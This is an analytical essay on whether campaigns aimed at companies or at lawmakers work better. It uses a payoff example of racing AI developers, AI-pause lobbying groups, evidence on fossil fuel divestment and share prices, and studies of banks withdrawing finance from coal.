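If investors sell oil shares because they expect climate laws, campaigners might do better to work on the laws. Robert Reich, who was labor secretary under President Clinton, makes the general argument for putting law first in his 2007 book *Supercapitalism*. He thinks people want low prices and high returns as shoppers and savers, but as citizens they dislike what companies do to provide them.

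In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Supercapitalism* (2007), Reich argued that technology and trade have given shoppers and investors far more choice since the 1970s, so a company that gives up profit for a good cause risks losing both to competitors. He called it absurd to expect Walmart to behave differently unless the law changes. He would call a good deed that raises profits good business, and he expects companies to stick to public relations when a good deed would lower them.

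A law avoids this problem by putting the cost on every company at once. Reich's examples are the American laws against child labor and for the 40-hour week, which voters accepted even though they raised prices. spiked's *Sacrifice disguised as democracy* (2008) quotes him as willing to give up some of his own gains as a consumer and investor "as long as I knew everyone else was too". A shareholder vote makes every owner of one company pay, but a law also covers its competitors, including private companies and those whose founders hold most of the votes.

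A promise covers only the company that makes it, and that company can drop it, as Ford did. When a famous bank makes such a promise, lesser-known banks can take over its loans. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies pledged to say what level of risk they would not accept. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a joint appeal by scientists and former heads of state, objects that nothing stops a company from setting that level too high or not setting one.

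Reich also told the news site Capital & Main that people who expect companies to sacrifice shareholder value are falling for a scam that distracts them from politics. He had once tried pressing companies himself. De Long recalls in *From Beast to Beauty* that in 1996, when the Clinton administration had no money for the worker training Reich wanted, Reich concluded that companies should have to do more if government did less.

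Reich may be right about the distraction, but it is hard to measure. He assumes that people who campaign against companies would otherwise have lobbied lawmakers. The Swarthmore students could meet their trustees on campus but had no such access to senators, so without the campaign some of them might have done nothing. *The Monster of Supercapitalism* (2010), an article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, rejects his view more broadly, arguing that business, law and democracy all depend on morality.

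### Five developers

Competition among AI developers is the clearest example of the case for law. Suppose five companies are each building a more powerful model, and each expects to earn $10 billion from it. There is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would cost each company $60 billion, an average loss of $6 billion each. Assume the chance is the same whether one company goes ahead or all five do, since one dangerous model is enough to cause the disaster.

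A company that stops while others go on earns only $2 billion, from its older models, and the others share the business it loses. If all five stop, customers have nothing newer to switch to, and each company earns $7 billion. After subtracting the cost of the risk, the companies can expect:

| Who stops | Each company that stops | Each company that goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | $4 billion |
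| One company | −$4 billion | $6 billion |
| Four companies | −$4 billion | $36 billion |
| All five | $7 billion | |

All five would be better off if they all stopped. But a company that stops alone turns an expected gain of $4 billion into a loss of $4 billion, and the world is in as much danger as before. If the other four have stopped, it can make $36 billion by continuing. So each company continues, whatever it expects the others to do.

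Activists who press only one of the five companies would have to threaten it with more than $8 billion in losses, and winning would change nothing. A rule that stops all five leaves each $3 billion better off and removes the danger, so the companies have a reason to ask for one. Each also has a reason to seek an exemption, worth $29 billion if no other company got one, so the rule needs inspectors and penalties.

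Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that Demis Hassabis would be fired and replaced if he tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he heads. He also thinks that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it would have bought, because Nvidia can sell every chip it makes.

He contrasts this with coal. Campaigners who block one power station keep some carbon dioxide out of the air, so a partial victory is worth something. He thinks stopping 5 percent of AI research would only delay the disaster slightly. A campaign that wins over three banks out of ten may therefore be a fair success against coal but fail to prevent extinction from AI. A partial victory still counts for someone who objects to one AI company's treatment of its users or its sales to the military.

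The example also assumes that the five companies are equally advanced and equally careful. If the leading company were two years ahead and stopped, that could delay the danger by up to two years, perhaps long enough to pass a law. The danger would fall if the most careless company stopped, but it might rise if the most careful one did. Some company leaders give this last possibility as their reason for staying in the race.

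### When some developers are abroad

If two of the five companies are abroad, a national law stops only the other three. Each of those three can expect to lose $4 billion, and each of the two abroad gains $16 billion. The chance of disaster is still 10 percent, so the national law has the same weakness as one company's promise.

Yudkowsky made this objection to a proposed national ban on new datacenters. Its sponsors then added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. But companies can get around export bans. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips for a Huawei phone that the controls were meant to block. Making phone chips is still far short of making the thousands of processors needed to train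 a frontier model.

Yudkowsky therefore wants a treaty. Governments would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision, and if diplomacy failed, they would destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. He says openly that this rests on force, but he wants everyone to be able to predict and avoid it.

Countries may have more reason to cooperate than the companies in the example. ControlAI, which lobbies for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argued in its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* to the American government that superintelligence would threaten the United States whoever built it. In the example, a similar belief would give a company a reason to stop. If the disaster would cost each company $600 billion, the risk would cost each of them $60 billion on average. A company that went on after the other four had stopped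 would then expect to lose $18 billion, when it could have made $7 billion by stopping.

A government that believes the danger is great enough to stop would still go on if it expected others to. The remaining problem is trust, which inspections can help with. A treaty therefore becomes much easier to reach if governments believe the danger is that great, and much of the lobbying aims to convince them.

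### Why some AI groups lobby lawmakers

Under *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI drafts laws against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then explains them to lawmakers, civil servants, journalists and anyone else with a part in the democratic process. The group wants individual countries to act first and then build support for a treaty.

ControlAI explains why it puts law first in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence). It has met lawmakers more than 300 times, and most had never been told that AI might cause human extinction. It argues that governments rarely take bold positions alone, so concern has to come from many directions at once. It expects less organised opposition than most political campaigns meet, because almost nobody wants to die. It guesses that its chance of winning a ban is about 10 percent with $50 million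 a year and 30 percent with $500 million. One reader replied that these figures were far too high and asked for ControlAI's forecasting record.

In under three months, ControlAI's first British campaign won the public support of more than 20 parliamentarians, over a third of those it had briefed. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, counts more than 110 British lawmakers in the group's coalition. That is quick progress for a small group, but a politician risks much less by signing a statement than by voting for a law that her own government opposes.

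PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, puts more weight on voters. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group she agreed with it but needed more public support. They conclude that lawmakers have heard good arguments but lack a reason to act on them. They describe the AI race as a coordination problem that only a treaty can solve, because some companies and governments will never stop willingly, and they accept that one developer pausing alone is not a long-term solution.

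The movement is still small. PauseAI says it has spent about $600,000 since 2023, and the largest protest it has helped run drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. *One year of PauseAI UK*, by the British branch's organiser, says half of them came with another group, which campaigns on the harms AI does now. The organiser hopes protests will keep doubling every seven months, but a reader pointed out that turnout among people who specifically wanted a pause had been roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years.

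PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also describes a route similar to a corporate campaign. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train advanced AI, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. If any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop too, so PauseAI wants to lobby these companies and the governments with power over them. In the example, a supplier's refusal would stop all five developers at once, as a law would. But Nvidia would have to give up the business that has made it the most valuable company in the world, so it is a much harder target than a bank with a few coal loans.

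Lobbying governments about AI could also backfire. One critic of ControlAI's plan points out that fear of AI led Elon Musk to help found OpenAI, and he expects that politicians who learn how powerful AI could be will race for it too. A defender of the plan replies that democratic decisions involve many more people than starting a company does, which should favor caution.

In the discussion under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, another reader raised the risk of regulatory capture. The United States created the Interstate Commerce Commission to restrain the railroads, but the railroads may have ended up using it against their competitors. AI companies could similarly win an exemption for "safety research" and have the government stop everyone else. PauseAI answers that a single, clear demand makes such changes easier to spot, though supporters would still have to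 notice the exemption in time.

### Slow laws and repealed laws

Reich's own figures show how hard it is to pass a law that companies oppose. He counted 7,000 lobbyists in Washington in 1975, 35,000 in 1993 and nearly 60,000 in 2007. He concluded that nobody would restrain business until voters had cleaned up politics, for instance by sending all campaign donations through a blind trust so that candidates could not tell who had donated. He also said that the system would not reform itself from within. So anyone who follows his advice has to win a political reform before they can get the law they want, and the politicians who would have to pass that reform benefit from the present system.

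Even a popular cause can take a long time. Congress passed sanctions on South Africa 27 years after the first call for a boycott. AI campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years can't wait that long.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would create a federal department for AI and halt work on advanced models until the department had written safety rules. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it also calls for international agreements against building superintelligence elsewhere.

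Both versions of the bill are still in committee. The Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. But President Trump opposes such rules, and one of his executive orders rules out compulsory licences for new models. Unless he changes his mind or two-thirds of each house overrides his veto, the ban can't become law before 2029.

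A law can also be short-lived. Australia began charging companies for their carbon emissions in 2012 and repealed the charge in 2014. Still, a government that repeals a law has to win a vote in public, while Ford's managers could drop their promise by themselves.

### Winning over companies first

Some campaigners take a middle view and press companies because they think this makes a law easier to pass. Reich's account of Washington gives them some support. He said most lobbyists are fighting other businesses, and most regulations exist because some part of business wanted them. Campaigners could therefore try to get part of the industry to want the law.

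The example of the five developers shows how this might work. A company that is still racing gains $3 billion from a rule that stops everyone. A company that has already stopped alone gains $11 billion, because the rule turns its loss of $4 billion into a profit of $7 billion. The company that stopped therefore has far more reason to lobby for the law, as Baron and Diermeier would expect of a company that has accepted higher costs. But a company whose promise cost it nothing has no losses to recover, and it may prefer to tell lawmakers that its promise makes the law unnecessary. Using a voluntary promise to weaken the demand for a law in this way is called pre-emption.

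A broken promise can also be useful to people who want a law. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed a letter from PauseAI UK accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, and in December several of the signatories spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety. This account comes from PauseAI UK, which has a stake in it, and Google may have had other reasons to grant access. But the letter got politicians to take a public position on AI safety, and they could hold the company to a promise it had already made.

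AI companies say they want some rules. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that executives at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have publicly called on regulators to work with them. But OpenAI has suggested raising the limits on AI as safety techniques improve, while Sanders wants a permanent ban, so the companies' help might get campaigners a much weaker law than they asked for.

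The best test of the middle view is what companies do when lawmakers try to make their promises compulsory. Pressing companies first is worth the effort if those that have made costly changes then lobby for the bill, and if such bills pass sooner than in industries where no company had moved. Reich is right if companies use their promises to argue against the bill, or if voters lose interest once a company has promised to behave. Researchers have run experiments on how voters react to such promises. It would also help to know how many people who start by campaigning against a company go on to lobby lawmakers, since Reich's claim that these campaigns waste energy assumes that they don't.

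## Does selling fossil fuel shares hurt the companies?

The divestment campaign has been running for about fifteen years. Many supporters hope that selling shares costs the oil companies money, and critics often dismiss the campaign because they think it doesn't. Some economic studies have found that divestment lowers share prices, while others have found no effect or a rise.

### Pledges and sales

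By November 2025, 1,667 institutions managing $40.76 trillion had promised some degree of divestment from fossil fuels (CleanTechnica, *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment*, 2025). The figures come from Stand.earth, the environmental group that keeps the list. The total was $3.4 trillion in December 2015 (*Divestment Commitments Pass the $3.4 trillion Mark at COP21*, 2015). It reached $39.2 trillion by October 2021 (Stand.earth, *1485 institutions with assets over $39.2 Trillion have committed to divest*, 2021) and has grown by only 4 percent since.

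These totals count everything the institutions manage, including government bonds and shares in companies unrelated to oil. A pension fund with $100 billion that sells $200 million of coal shares adds $100 billion to the total. The campaigners themselves pointed this out in 2015 and added that some pledges were partial. *Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* lists 116 announcements from 2014 to 2019, of which 49 covered all fossil fuels and 40 covered only coal. Private businesses accounted for nearly 90 percent of the total at the end of 2016, according to RenewEconomy (2016). One of them was the German insurer Allianz, whose 2015 pledge applied only to coal.

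Hansen and Pollin (2022) estimated in *Economics and climate justice activism* that by early 2018, institutions managing a little over $6 trillion had divested about $36 billion of fossil fuel shares and bonds, or roughly 60 cents for every $100 they managed. At the same rate, the institutions in the latest total would have divested about $235 billion. For comparison, a price war and the pandemic cut the market value of American oil and gas companies from $1.27 trillion to $700 billion between January and April 2020.

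*Divestment From Fossil Fuels*, by Trouvé and Naef, tracks who owned the shares rather than who pledged to sell them. It uses about 30 million records of investors' holdings in the 312 largest fossil fuel companies from 2004 to 2021. Some churches, universities and public funds had sold their shares. Other large investors mostly sold when the oil price dropped or a recession began, and few seem to have sold because of climate policy. The records are unreliable for small investors, because a holding that falls below the reporting threshold looks the same as one that has been sold, but they are good for the biggest fund managers, whose sales would matter most.

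### Less than one basis point

If divestment lowers a company's share price, buyers earn a higher return on the same profits. The company then has to offer that return to anyone who buys its new shares, so its cost of capital rises. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculated the size of this increase in *The Impact of Impact Investing*.

Their formula has three inputs: the share of investors' money that avoids the targeted companies, the targets' weight in the market, and the correlation between the targets' returns and those of other companies. A correlation of 1 means that the two groups of shares rise and fall in step, and 0 means that their movements are unrelated. In the standard textbook model of risk and return, if the targeted shares are about as volatile as the whole market, the same inputs give roughly:

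rise in cost of capital = *m* × *t* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

Here *m* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe government bonds, *t* is the targets' weight in the market, *ρ* is the correlation, and *s* is the fraction of money that stays away. The last part of the formula measures how much more of the unwanted shares everyone else has to hold, and the part with the correlation measures how much extra risk they take by holding them. If oil shares moved exactly like other shares, a buyer could swap one for the other at no extra risk, and the price would not have to fall.

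Berk and van Binsbergen put socially conscious investors at under 2 percent of American stock market wealth and the targeted companies at about a quarter of the market. They found the correlation to be very high. Suppose it is 0.93, and that investors expect an extra 6 percent, or 600 basis points, from shares. The calculation is then:

600 × 0.25 × 0.135 × 0.0204 = 0.41 basis points

Berk and van Binsbergen's own estimate of the rise in the required return is 0.44 basis points. A company that needed a mine to earn 7 percent before the campaign would now need it to earn 7.0044 percent, a difference that would stop hardly any mines. Using a much higher estimate of socially conscious money, from a trade group that promotes such investing, they got 8 basis points, according to Stanford GSB's *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*. In the example, the rise would be 20 basis points if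 half of all investors' money stayed away and 81 if four-fifths did. Berk and van Binsbergen also conclude that socially responsible investors would need over 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

Their targets include many companies besides fossil fuel producers. If campaigners targeted only the producers, which make up 4 percent of the market and have a correlation of 0.6 with other shares, the effect would be 0.3 basis points. The smaller weight lowers the effect and the weaker correlation raises it. The effect would be 0.7 basis points if the producers' shares were 50 percent more volatile than the market.

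Berk and van Binsbergen tested their prediction on the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the largest social index fund follows. When a company joined or left the index because its social record had changed, its share price and cost of capital hardly moved. They advise concerned investors to buy shares and vote them, or to fund useful projects that nobody else would pay for.

Research on tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies, however, suggests that avoiding shares can lower their price. *The effect of Divestment from ESG Exchange Traded Funds*, by Gehricke, Aschakulporn and colleagues, reports that Hong and Kacperczyk found in 2009 that these companies' shares were 15 to 20 percent too cheap because many institutions avoided them. The shares then earned 3.5 percentage points a year more than comparable ones. Luo and Balvers, in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, found that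 this extra return varies with the wealth of socially responsible investors, as it should if avoidance causes it. But a later study by Eccles, Rajgopal and Xie, which also covered fossil fuels, found no significant difference in share valuations, though the shunned companies paid more for new debt.

The formula also covers only the effect of sellers having to find buyers. It leaves out the effect of a public pledge on investors who had no plans to sell, which Becht and colleagues think matters more. Researchers have looked for that effect in share prices.

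### What happened to share prices

The oldest evidence comes from the boycott of South Africa. According to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008), Teoh and colleagues studied market movements around ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986 and found no clear effect. They attributed this to how little business the companies did in South Africa. Oil is an oil company's main business, so the result may not apply to fossil fuel divestment.

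*Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* compares the share performance of 51 fossil fuel companies listed in the United States with the rest of the market around each of the 116 announcements. The companies did worse over every period, and the gap widened with time. To see how such a fall would affect a company's cost of capital, suppose a share costs $100 and will pay its owner $8 a year forever. If the price drops to $99.65, a new buyer earns 8.028 percent, so the cost of capital has risen by about 3 basis points. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other periods.

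| Trading days around the announcement | Average shortfall | Rise in an 8 percent cost of capital, if the fall lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The day itself | 0.07% | 0.6 basis points |
| 5 days | 0.35% | 3 basis points |
| 33 days | 3.53% | 29 basis points |
| 63 days | 5.19% | 44 basis points |

The one-day fall is about as small as Berk and van Binsbergen's formula suggests. The 63-day fall would matter to a company, but the announcements probably did not cause most of it. They came about every 18 days, so each three-month period contained about five, and the longer averages mostly measure how badly fossil fuel shares did from 2014 to 2019. The averages in the table adjust for overall market movements but not for the oil price, which fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Adding the oil price to a statistical model of the five-day returns raised the share of the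 variation it explained from 5 to 14 percent.

The results also look more certain than they are. The researchers counted each pairing of a company with an announcement as a separate event, for nearly 5,000 in total. But the 51 oil and coal shares tend to rise and fall together, so there were far fewer independent tests.

*The Impact of Divestment Announcements on the Share Price* (Dordi and Weber, 2019) covers 24 events between 2012 and 2015, including pledges, endorsements by famous people and a climate march. For 13 of them, fossil fuel shares moved one way over three days and the other way over 21 days. After a Norwegian pension fund said in November 2014 that it would drop coal, the shares did 0.1 percent better than expected over three days and 5.7 percent worse over 21. But three days after the announcement, the OPEC oil producers decided not to cut output, and the oil price plunged.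 The paper also wrongly lists Swarthmore College as having divested in May 2013.

Hansen and Pollin tested whether the share prices of fossil fuel companies moved around the dates of divestment commitments, after controlling for changes in oil, gas and coal prices. They found no significant financial damage.

Gehricke and colleagues found the largest effects by studying sales instead of announcements. They looked at 176 exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and usually copy an index. All were ESG funds, which choose companies by environmental, social and governance standards. Between 2013 and 2022, these funds sold their entire holding in a company 45,397 times, in every kind of industry. For each extra fund that sold out of a company, the company's shares returned 1.14 percentage points less in the next quarter and 0.25 points less in the one after, though part of this loss later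 reversed. When at least five funds sold out in the same quarter, the shares lost about 16 percent over the next five quarters and did not recover. The company's cost of capital also rose, most clearly in the fifth quarter.

If the sales caused those falls, divestment can hurt companies when many funds sell at once. But Gehricke and colleagues did not know why the funds sold. An index fund has to sell a company's shares when the company drops out of the index, which often happens because the company is already doing badly. Gehricke and colleagues also left out every sale where the fund later bought the shares back. That may have removed many of the companies that recovered, which would make the remaining losses look larger and longer.

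In *Investor Attention to the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement and Stock Returns*, El Ouadghiri, Gomes and colleagues found that American fossil fuel shares did better compared with other shares when weekly attention to divestment rose, even after they controlled for conditions in the energy market. They measured attention by Google searches, news coverage and visits to the Wikipedia page. They suggest that the campaign draws bargain hunters to shares that are already cheap.

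This conflicts less with the other results than it seems to. If enough investors avoid a share, its price falls once, and from then on anyone who owns it earns more for each dollar invested. A study of the days around an announcement might find the fall, while one that begins later might find the higher returns. So oil investors' gains or losses in a given week don't prove whether divestment has worked.

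A one-day fall in share price is weak evidence that divestment hurt a company, because the price may recover by the end of the month or other news may have caused the fall. Even a lasting fall may do little harm, since many large oil companies pay for their drilling out of profits. To show that divestment reduced emissions, a researcher would have to follow a company for years and show that it paid more for capital, then built less, and that no other company, such as a state oil producer, built more instead. None of the share price studies does this. The study of 116 announcements remarks that the companies had changed very little about how they did business.

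### Dearer capital and dirtier companies

*Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) looked at what companies do when their financing costs change. It found that cheaper capital barely changed the environmental impact of green (low-emission) companies, while more expensive capital made brown (high-emission) companies significantly dirtier.

Cleaner equipment usually costs money now and pays off slowly, so a higher cost of capital can make it unprofitable. Suppose a steelmaker can spend $100 million on a cleaner furnace that will save $9 million a year forever. If its cost of capital is 8 percent, those savings are worth $112.5 million today, and it should buy the furnace. At 10 percent, they are worth only $90 million, so it will keep the old one.

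Small changes at brown companies can also outweigh large ones at green companies. If a power company emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a 1 percent cut saves 100,000 tonnes, twice what an insurer that emits 50,000 tonnes could save by eliminating all its emissions. In an earlier draft, Hartzmark and Shue complain that sustainable funds usually still exclude a brown company that has made a small, difficult cut, so the company gets no reward for making it.

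This is a good argument against avoiding steelmakers and power companies that could become cleaner. It applies less well to coal miners and oil producers, because most of the pollution comes from burning what they sell. A higher cost of capital may stop such a company from fixing its leaks, but it may also stop it from opening a new mine. The argument also depends on divestment raising the cost of capital by a noticeable amount. If the rise is under one basis point, it will prevent very few furnace purchases, so critics can't fully rely on both Berk and van Binsbergen's result and this one.

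A study by Rohleder and colleagues, which Gehricke and colleagues describe as the most convincing research on the subject, also found evidence of an effect. When actively managed funds sold the shares of companies with high emissions, the share prices fell and stayed down, and the companies later emitted less for each dollar of revenue. For an oil company, though, emissions per dollar also fall when the oil price rises, even if it pumps as much as before.

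### Stigma

Most organisers never expected the sales to do much damage. Ivo Welch, one of the economists who studied South Africa, told an audience at the University of California, Los Angeles that even the embargo seemed to have had "zero effect economically", and a campaigner replied that divestment was a political tool (Daily Bruin, 2014).

In their 2013 Oxford study, *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign*, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury expected divestment to have little direct effect on share prices, because the companies are huge and less worried investors would buy whatever others sold. They thought coal companies were more exposed because those companies are smaller and pollute more. But they argued that the indirect effects could be large in the long run. Divestment could make owning fossil fuel shares less respectable, and governments would find it easier to regulate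 the industry as more investors and voters turned against it.

They also described how a successful campaign spreads, with religious groups selling first, followed by universities, public funds and then the wider market. The first three groups have acted roughly as predicted, but Trouvé and Naef's ownership records, which run to the end of 2021, show little sign that the wider market has followed.

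Some oil companies have publicly treated the campaign as a threat. Shell's 2017 annual report warned that divestment could have a "material adverse effect on the price of our securities". This warning is weak evidence of harm, because companies list many risks that never materialise, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Bob Dudley, then BP's chief executive, said the movement threatened energy security and the world economy, which at least suggests he thought it worth answering.

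The best evidence on how the divestment campaign affected public debate comes from Schifeling and Hoffman's 2017 study of McKibben and 350.org. They analysed the language of American news coverage of climate change to see which ideas gained ground after the campaign began. Divestment itself gained little, but previously marginal ideas, such as a carbon tax, got more attention and came to seem more legitimate. They attribute this to what scholars of social movements call a radical flank effect, in which a radical demand can make a milder one look reasonable.

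If so, a campaign aimed at companies can improve a law's chances without first hurting the companies. This fits Becht and colleagues' argument that pledges make investors expect stricter climate policy. But we can't tell from news coverage how much of the change was due to McKibben. Preparations for the 2015 Paris climate conference and Pope Francis's letter on the environment that spring also moved the debate. Congress has still not passed a carbon tax.

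## Can banks and insurers be made to stop serving coal, oil and gas?

A company that wants to build a coal mine or a gas terminal usually borrows the money and rarely sells new shares, because lenders want only interest and repayment, while new shareholders take part of every future profit. Between 2011 and 2021, listed power companies raised over four times as much from new debt as from new shares, after repayments and share buybacks, according to *Drivers of Firm Investment in Low and High-Carbon Energy*. In 2025, the world's 65 largest banks provided or arranged $906 billion in loans, bonds and share sales for fossil fuel companies, according to *Banking on Climate Chaos* (2026), a yearly ranking by a coalition of campaign groups. Share sales made up less than 2 percent of that total.

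Green and Vallee (2024) explain in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* why lenders are also harder to replace than shareholders. A bank that has lent to a company for years knows its business, and a new bank would have to learn it, so switching is slow and costly. Banks also underwrite companies' bonds, which means finding buyers for them. A bank that refuses to do this can make it harder for a company to raise money, even if it has never lent to that company.

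### Ranking banks and grading insurers

JPMorgan Chase came first in the 2026 ranking, with $58.2 billion of fossil fuel financing in 2025. Ranking by dollars puts mostly big banks at the top. Truist, an American bank that is 63rd of the 65 banks by size, provided $21 billion, far more relative to its size than JPMorgan.

The campaigners' totals include only part of a loan if the borrower also has other businesses. But they include the whole of a credit line each time a bank opens, renews or amends it, even if the company never draws on it. A company that renews a $5 billion line in 2023 and amends it in 2025 adds $10 billion to the totals and may not have borrowed anything. Some banks object to this, and the campaigners reply that a credit line reassures a company's other lenders and gives it cash when oil prices drop. That is a fair reason to include credit lines, but it makes the totals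 a better measure of banks' willingness to back these companies than of how much the companies spend on new wells. The 2025 total also includes $52 billion for takeovers, which don't build anything new.

Insurers are in some ways a better target than banks. A power station has to renew its cover about once a year, so an insurer can soon stop covering an existing one, while a bank usually has to wait until its loan falls due. Insurers also pass part of their largest risks to reinsurers, and a few firms such as Munich Re and Swiss Re dominate that business. Insure Our Future, another coalition of campaign groups, has published scorecards since 2017 that grade about 30 large insurers and reinsurers on their fossil fuel policies. By 2022 about 40 insurers had limited their cover for coal. Campaigners have also pressed insurers over single projects, such as Adani's coal mine in Australia.

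Insurance contracts are private, so the scorecards mostly grade insurers on what they promise. The best evidence on what refusing service achieves comes from banks, because researchers can check records of large loans and bond sales.

### A project, a company or a fuel

Suppose a power company earns $4 billion of its $10 billion yearly revenue from coal and wants $1 billion for a new coal-fired power station. Whether its bank will provide the money depends on how the bank has worded its coal policy.

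If a bank refuses only coal projects, it won't provide project finance for a new coal power station, meaning a loan repaid from the station's income. But it can still lend the company building the station $1 billion for general purposes, and the company can spend the money on the station. This is a large gap, because by campaigners' count only 4.2 percent of fossil fuel deals in 2025 were purely project finance.

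If a bank refuses companies that earn more than half their revenue from coal, a company with $10 billion in revenue, 40 percent of it from coal, still qualifies. If the bank later lowers its limit to 30 percent, the company can still qualify by buying a gas business with $4 billion in revenue. Coal then provides 29 percent of its revenue, although it burns as much coal as before.

A bank that rules out coal entirely won't lend to companies that mine or burn it, or sell their bonds. Those companies then have to find another bank. They may also have trouble borrowing to replace their coal plants with wind farms, so many policies still allow loans for that purpose. This risk is real, because *Drivers of Firm Investment in Low and High-Carbon Energy* finds that in the rich countries of the OECD, cheaper debt led power companies to build more clean energy but not more fossil fuel plants. In other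 countries, it led them to build more fossil fuel plants.

Real policies often mix these approaches. From 2020 the Japanese bank MUFG refused to finance new coal power stations or mountaintop removal mines, but restricted little else. In 2019 Barclays stopped financing new or expanded coal projects. It then began dropping companies that earned more than 50 percent of their revenue from coal, with the limit falling to 30 percent in 2025 and 10 percent in 2030.

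### What happened when banks left coal

In 2020 Kevin Ball, the finance chief of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal, said that its banks supported it well. By 2023 he said that coal producers were finding it harder to attract outside funding. Green and Vallee tested whether bank policies had caused this kind of change.

They found 82 banks that had published coal policies between 2014 and 2021. Banks with such policies had previously provided about 60 percent of the coal industry's debt. Green and Vallee drew up a list of possible coal deals and scored each policy by the fraction it would forbid. MUFG scored 0.14 and Barclays 0.93, counting the limits due to take effect by 2030. They matched the policies to about 7,000 loans and 12,900 bonds issued by 486 coal companies. Then they calculated each company's exposure to the policies:

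exposure = sum over its banks of (bank's share of the company's past financing × strength of the bank's policy)

If both policies are fully in force, a company that used to raise 80 percent of its debt through Barclays and 20 percent through MUFG has an exposure of 0.77. If the shares are reversed, its exposure is 0.30. Green and Vallee used the companies' financing from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed, so the policies could not have influenced which banks the companies used. They also compared companies in the same country and of similar size, because a new national law or cheap gas should affect such companies in much the same way.

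Companies whose exposure to banks' coal policies was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) issued about 20 percent less debt a year. The drop was largest for small companies, miners and companies that did little besides coal. Green and Vallee found no sign that banks without coal policies took on these companies as new customers, or that the companies sold more shares instead.

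The most exposed companies had not been borrowing less before the policies began, which suggests that banks did not drop them just because their businesses were failing. In any given year, the same company also raised less from banks with strict policies than from its other banks, which a fall in its own need for money would not explain.

After 2015, a coal power station was 41 percent more likely to close in a given year if its owner's exposure was one standard deviation higher. Among the plants with public emissions records, which are in the United States, the European Union and Australia, those that stayed open also emitted less, probably because they ran less often.

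The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that bank policies had prevented 620 million tonnes of emissions by 2021, roughly a week of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The January 2024 draft had put the figure at a billion tonnes. The draft also projected that existing policies would prevent 15 billion tonnes by 2050, or 12 percent of the cut in coal power emissions consistent with keeping warming below two degrees, but that projection may also be too high.

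### Banks with general climate promises

Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, studied broader promises by 27 banks that had joined the Science Based Targets initiative, a joint project of the United Nations and environmental groups that checks companies' plans to cut emissions. The first banks joined in June 2015. The researchers followed 2,216 companies in many industries from 2013 to 2018, comparing those that had borrowed from these banks between 2000 and 2012 with those that had not, before and after the banks joined.

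Among companies that had borrowed from the committed banks, those with emissions one standard deviation higher ended up with 5.5 percent less debt. Bank debt fell by about 10 percent, and other kinds of debt did not make up for it. The banks usually stayed out of a loan rather than lending less or charging much more. The affected companies cut investment by 4 percent.

Companies with ties to the committed banks emitted less on average, but the heavy emitters among them that lost credit made no extra cuts over the next three years. Their environmental ratings improved slightly, mainly because raters thought they were more aware of opportunities in clean technology. Kacperczyk and Peydró call this greenwashing. The banks weren't convinced by companies' climate targets either, and cut lending most to heavy emitters that had announced them.

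Over 80 percent of the companies had ties to a committed bank, which leaves few for comparison and weakens the evidence on borrowing. When Kacperczyk and Peydró compared only companies in the same narrow industry, the fall in debt was about as large but no longer statistically significant. The finding on emissions covers only a company's own operations, and three years may be too short for new equipment to make a difference.

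Green and Vallee checked whether general climate promises like these could explain their results, and found that coal policies reduced borrowing by about as much after accounting for them. Emissions fell in their study but not in Kacperczyk and Peydró's, and the reason may be that the companies had different options. A coal power station that can't raise money can do little except run less or close, while a chemicals company can postpone cleaner equipment, as Hartzmark and Shue would expect, or sell its cleanest business. The heavy emitters in Kacperczyk and Peydró's study did shrink while their emissions stayed the same, which would fit such sales. Campaigners therefore seem to get more from a bank that promises to stop financing coal than from one that promises to lend less to heavy emitters in general.

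### Why coal gave way first

Most banks lost little money by giving up coal, and coal companies rely more on borrowing than large oil companies do. No other fuel emits more carbon for the same energy, so closing a coal plant lowers emissions whatever replaces it.

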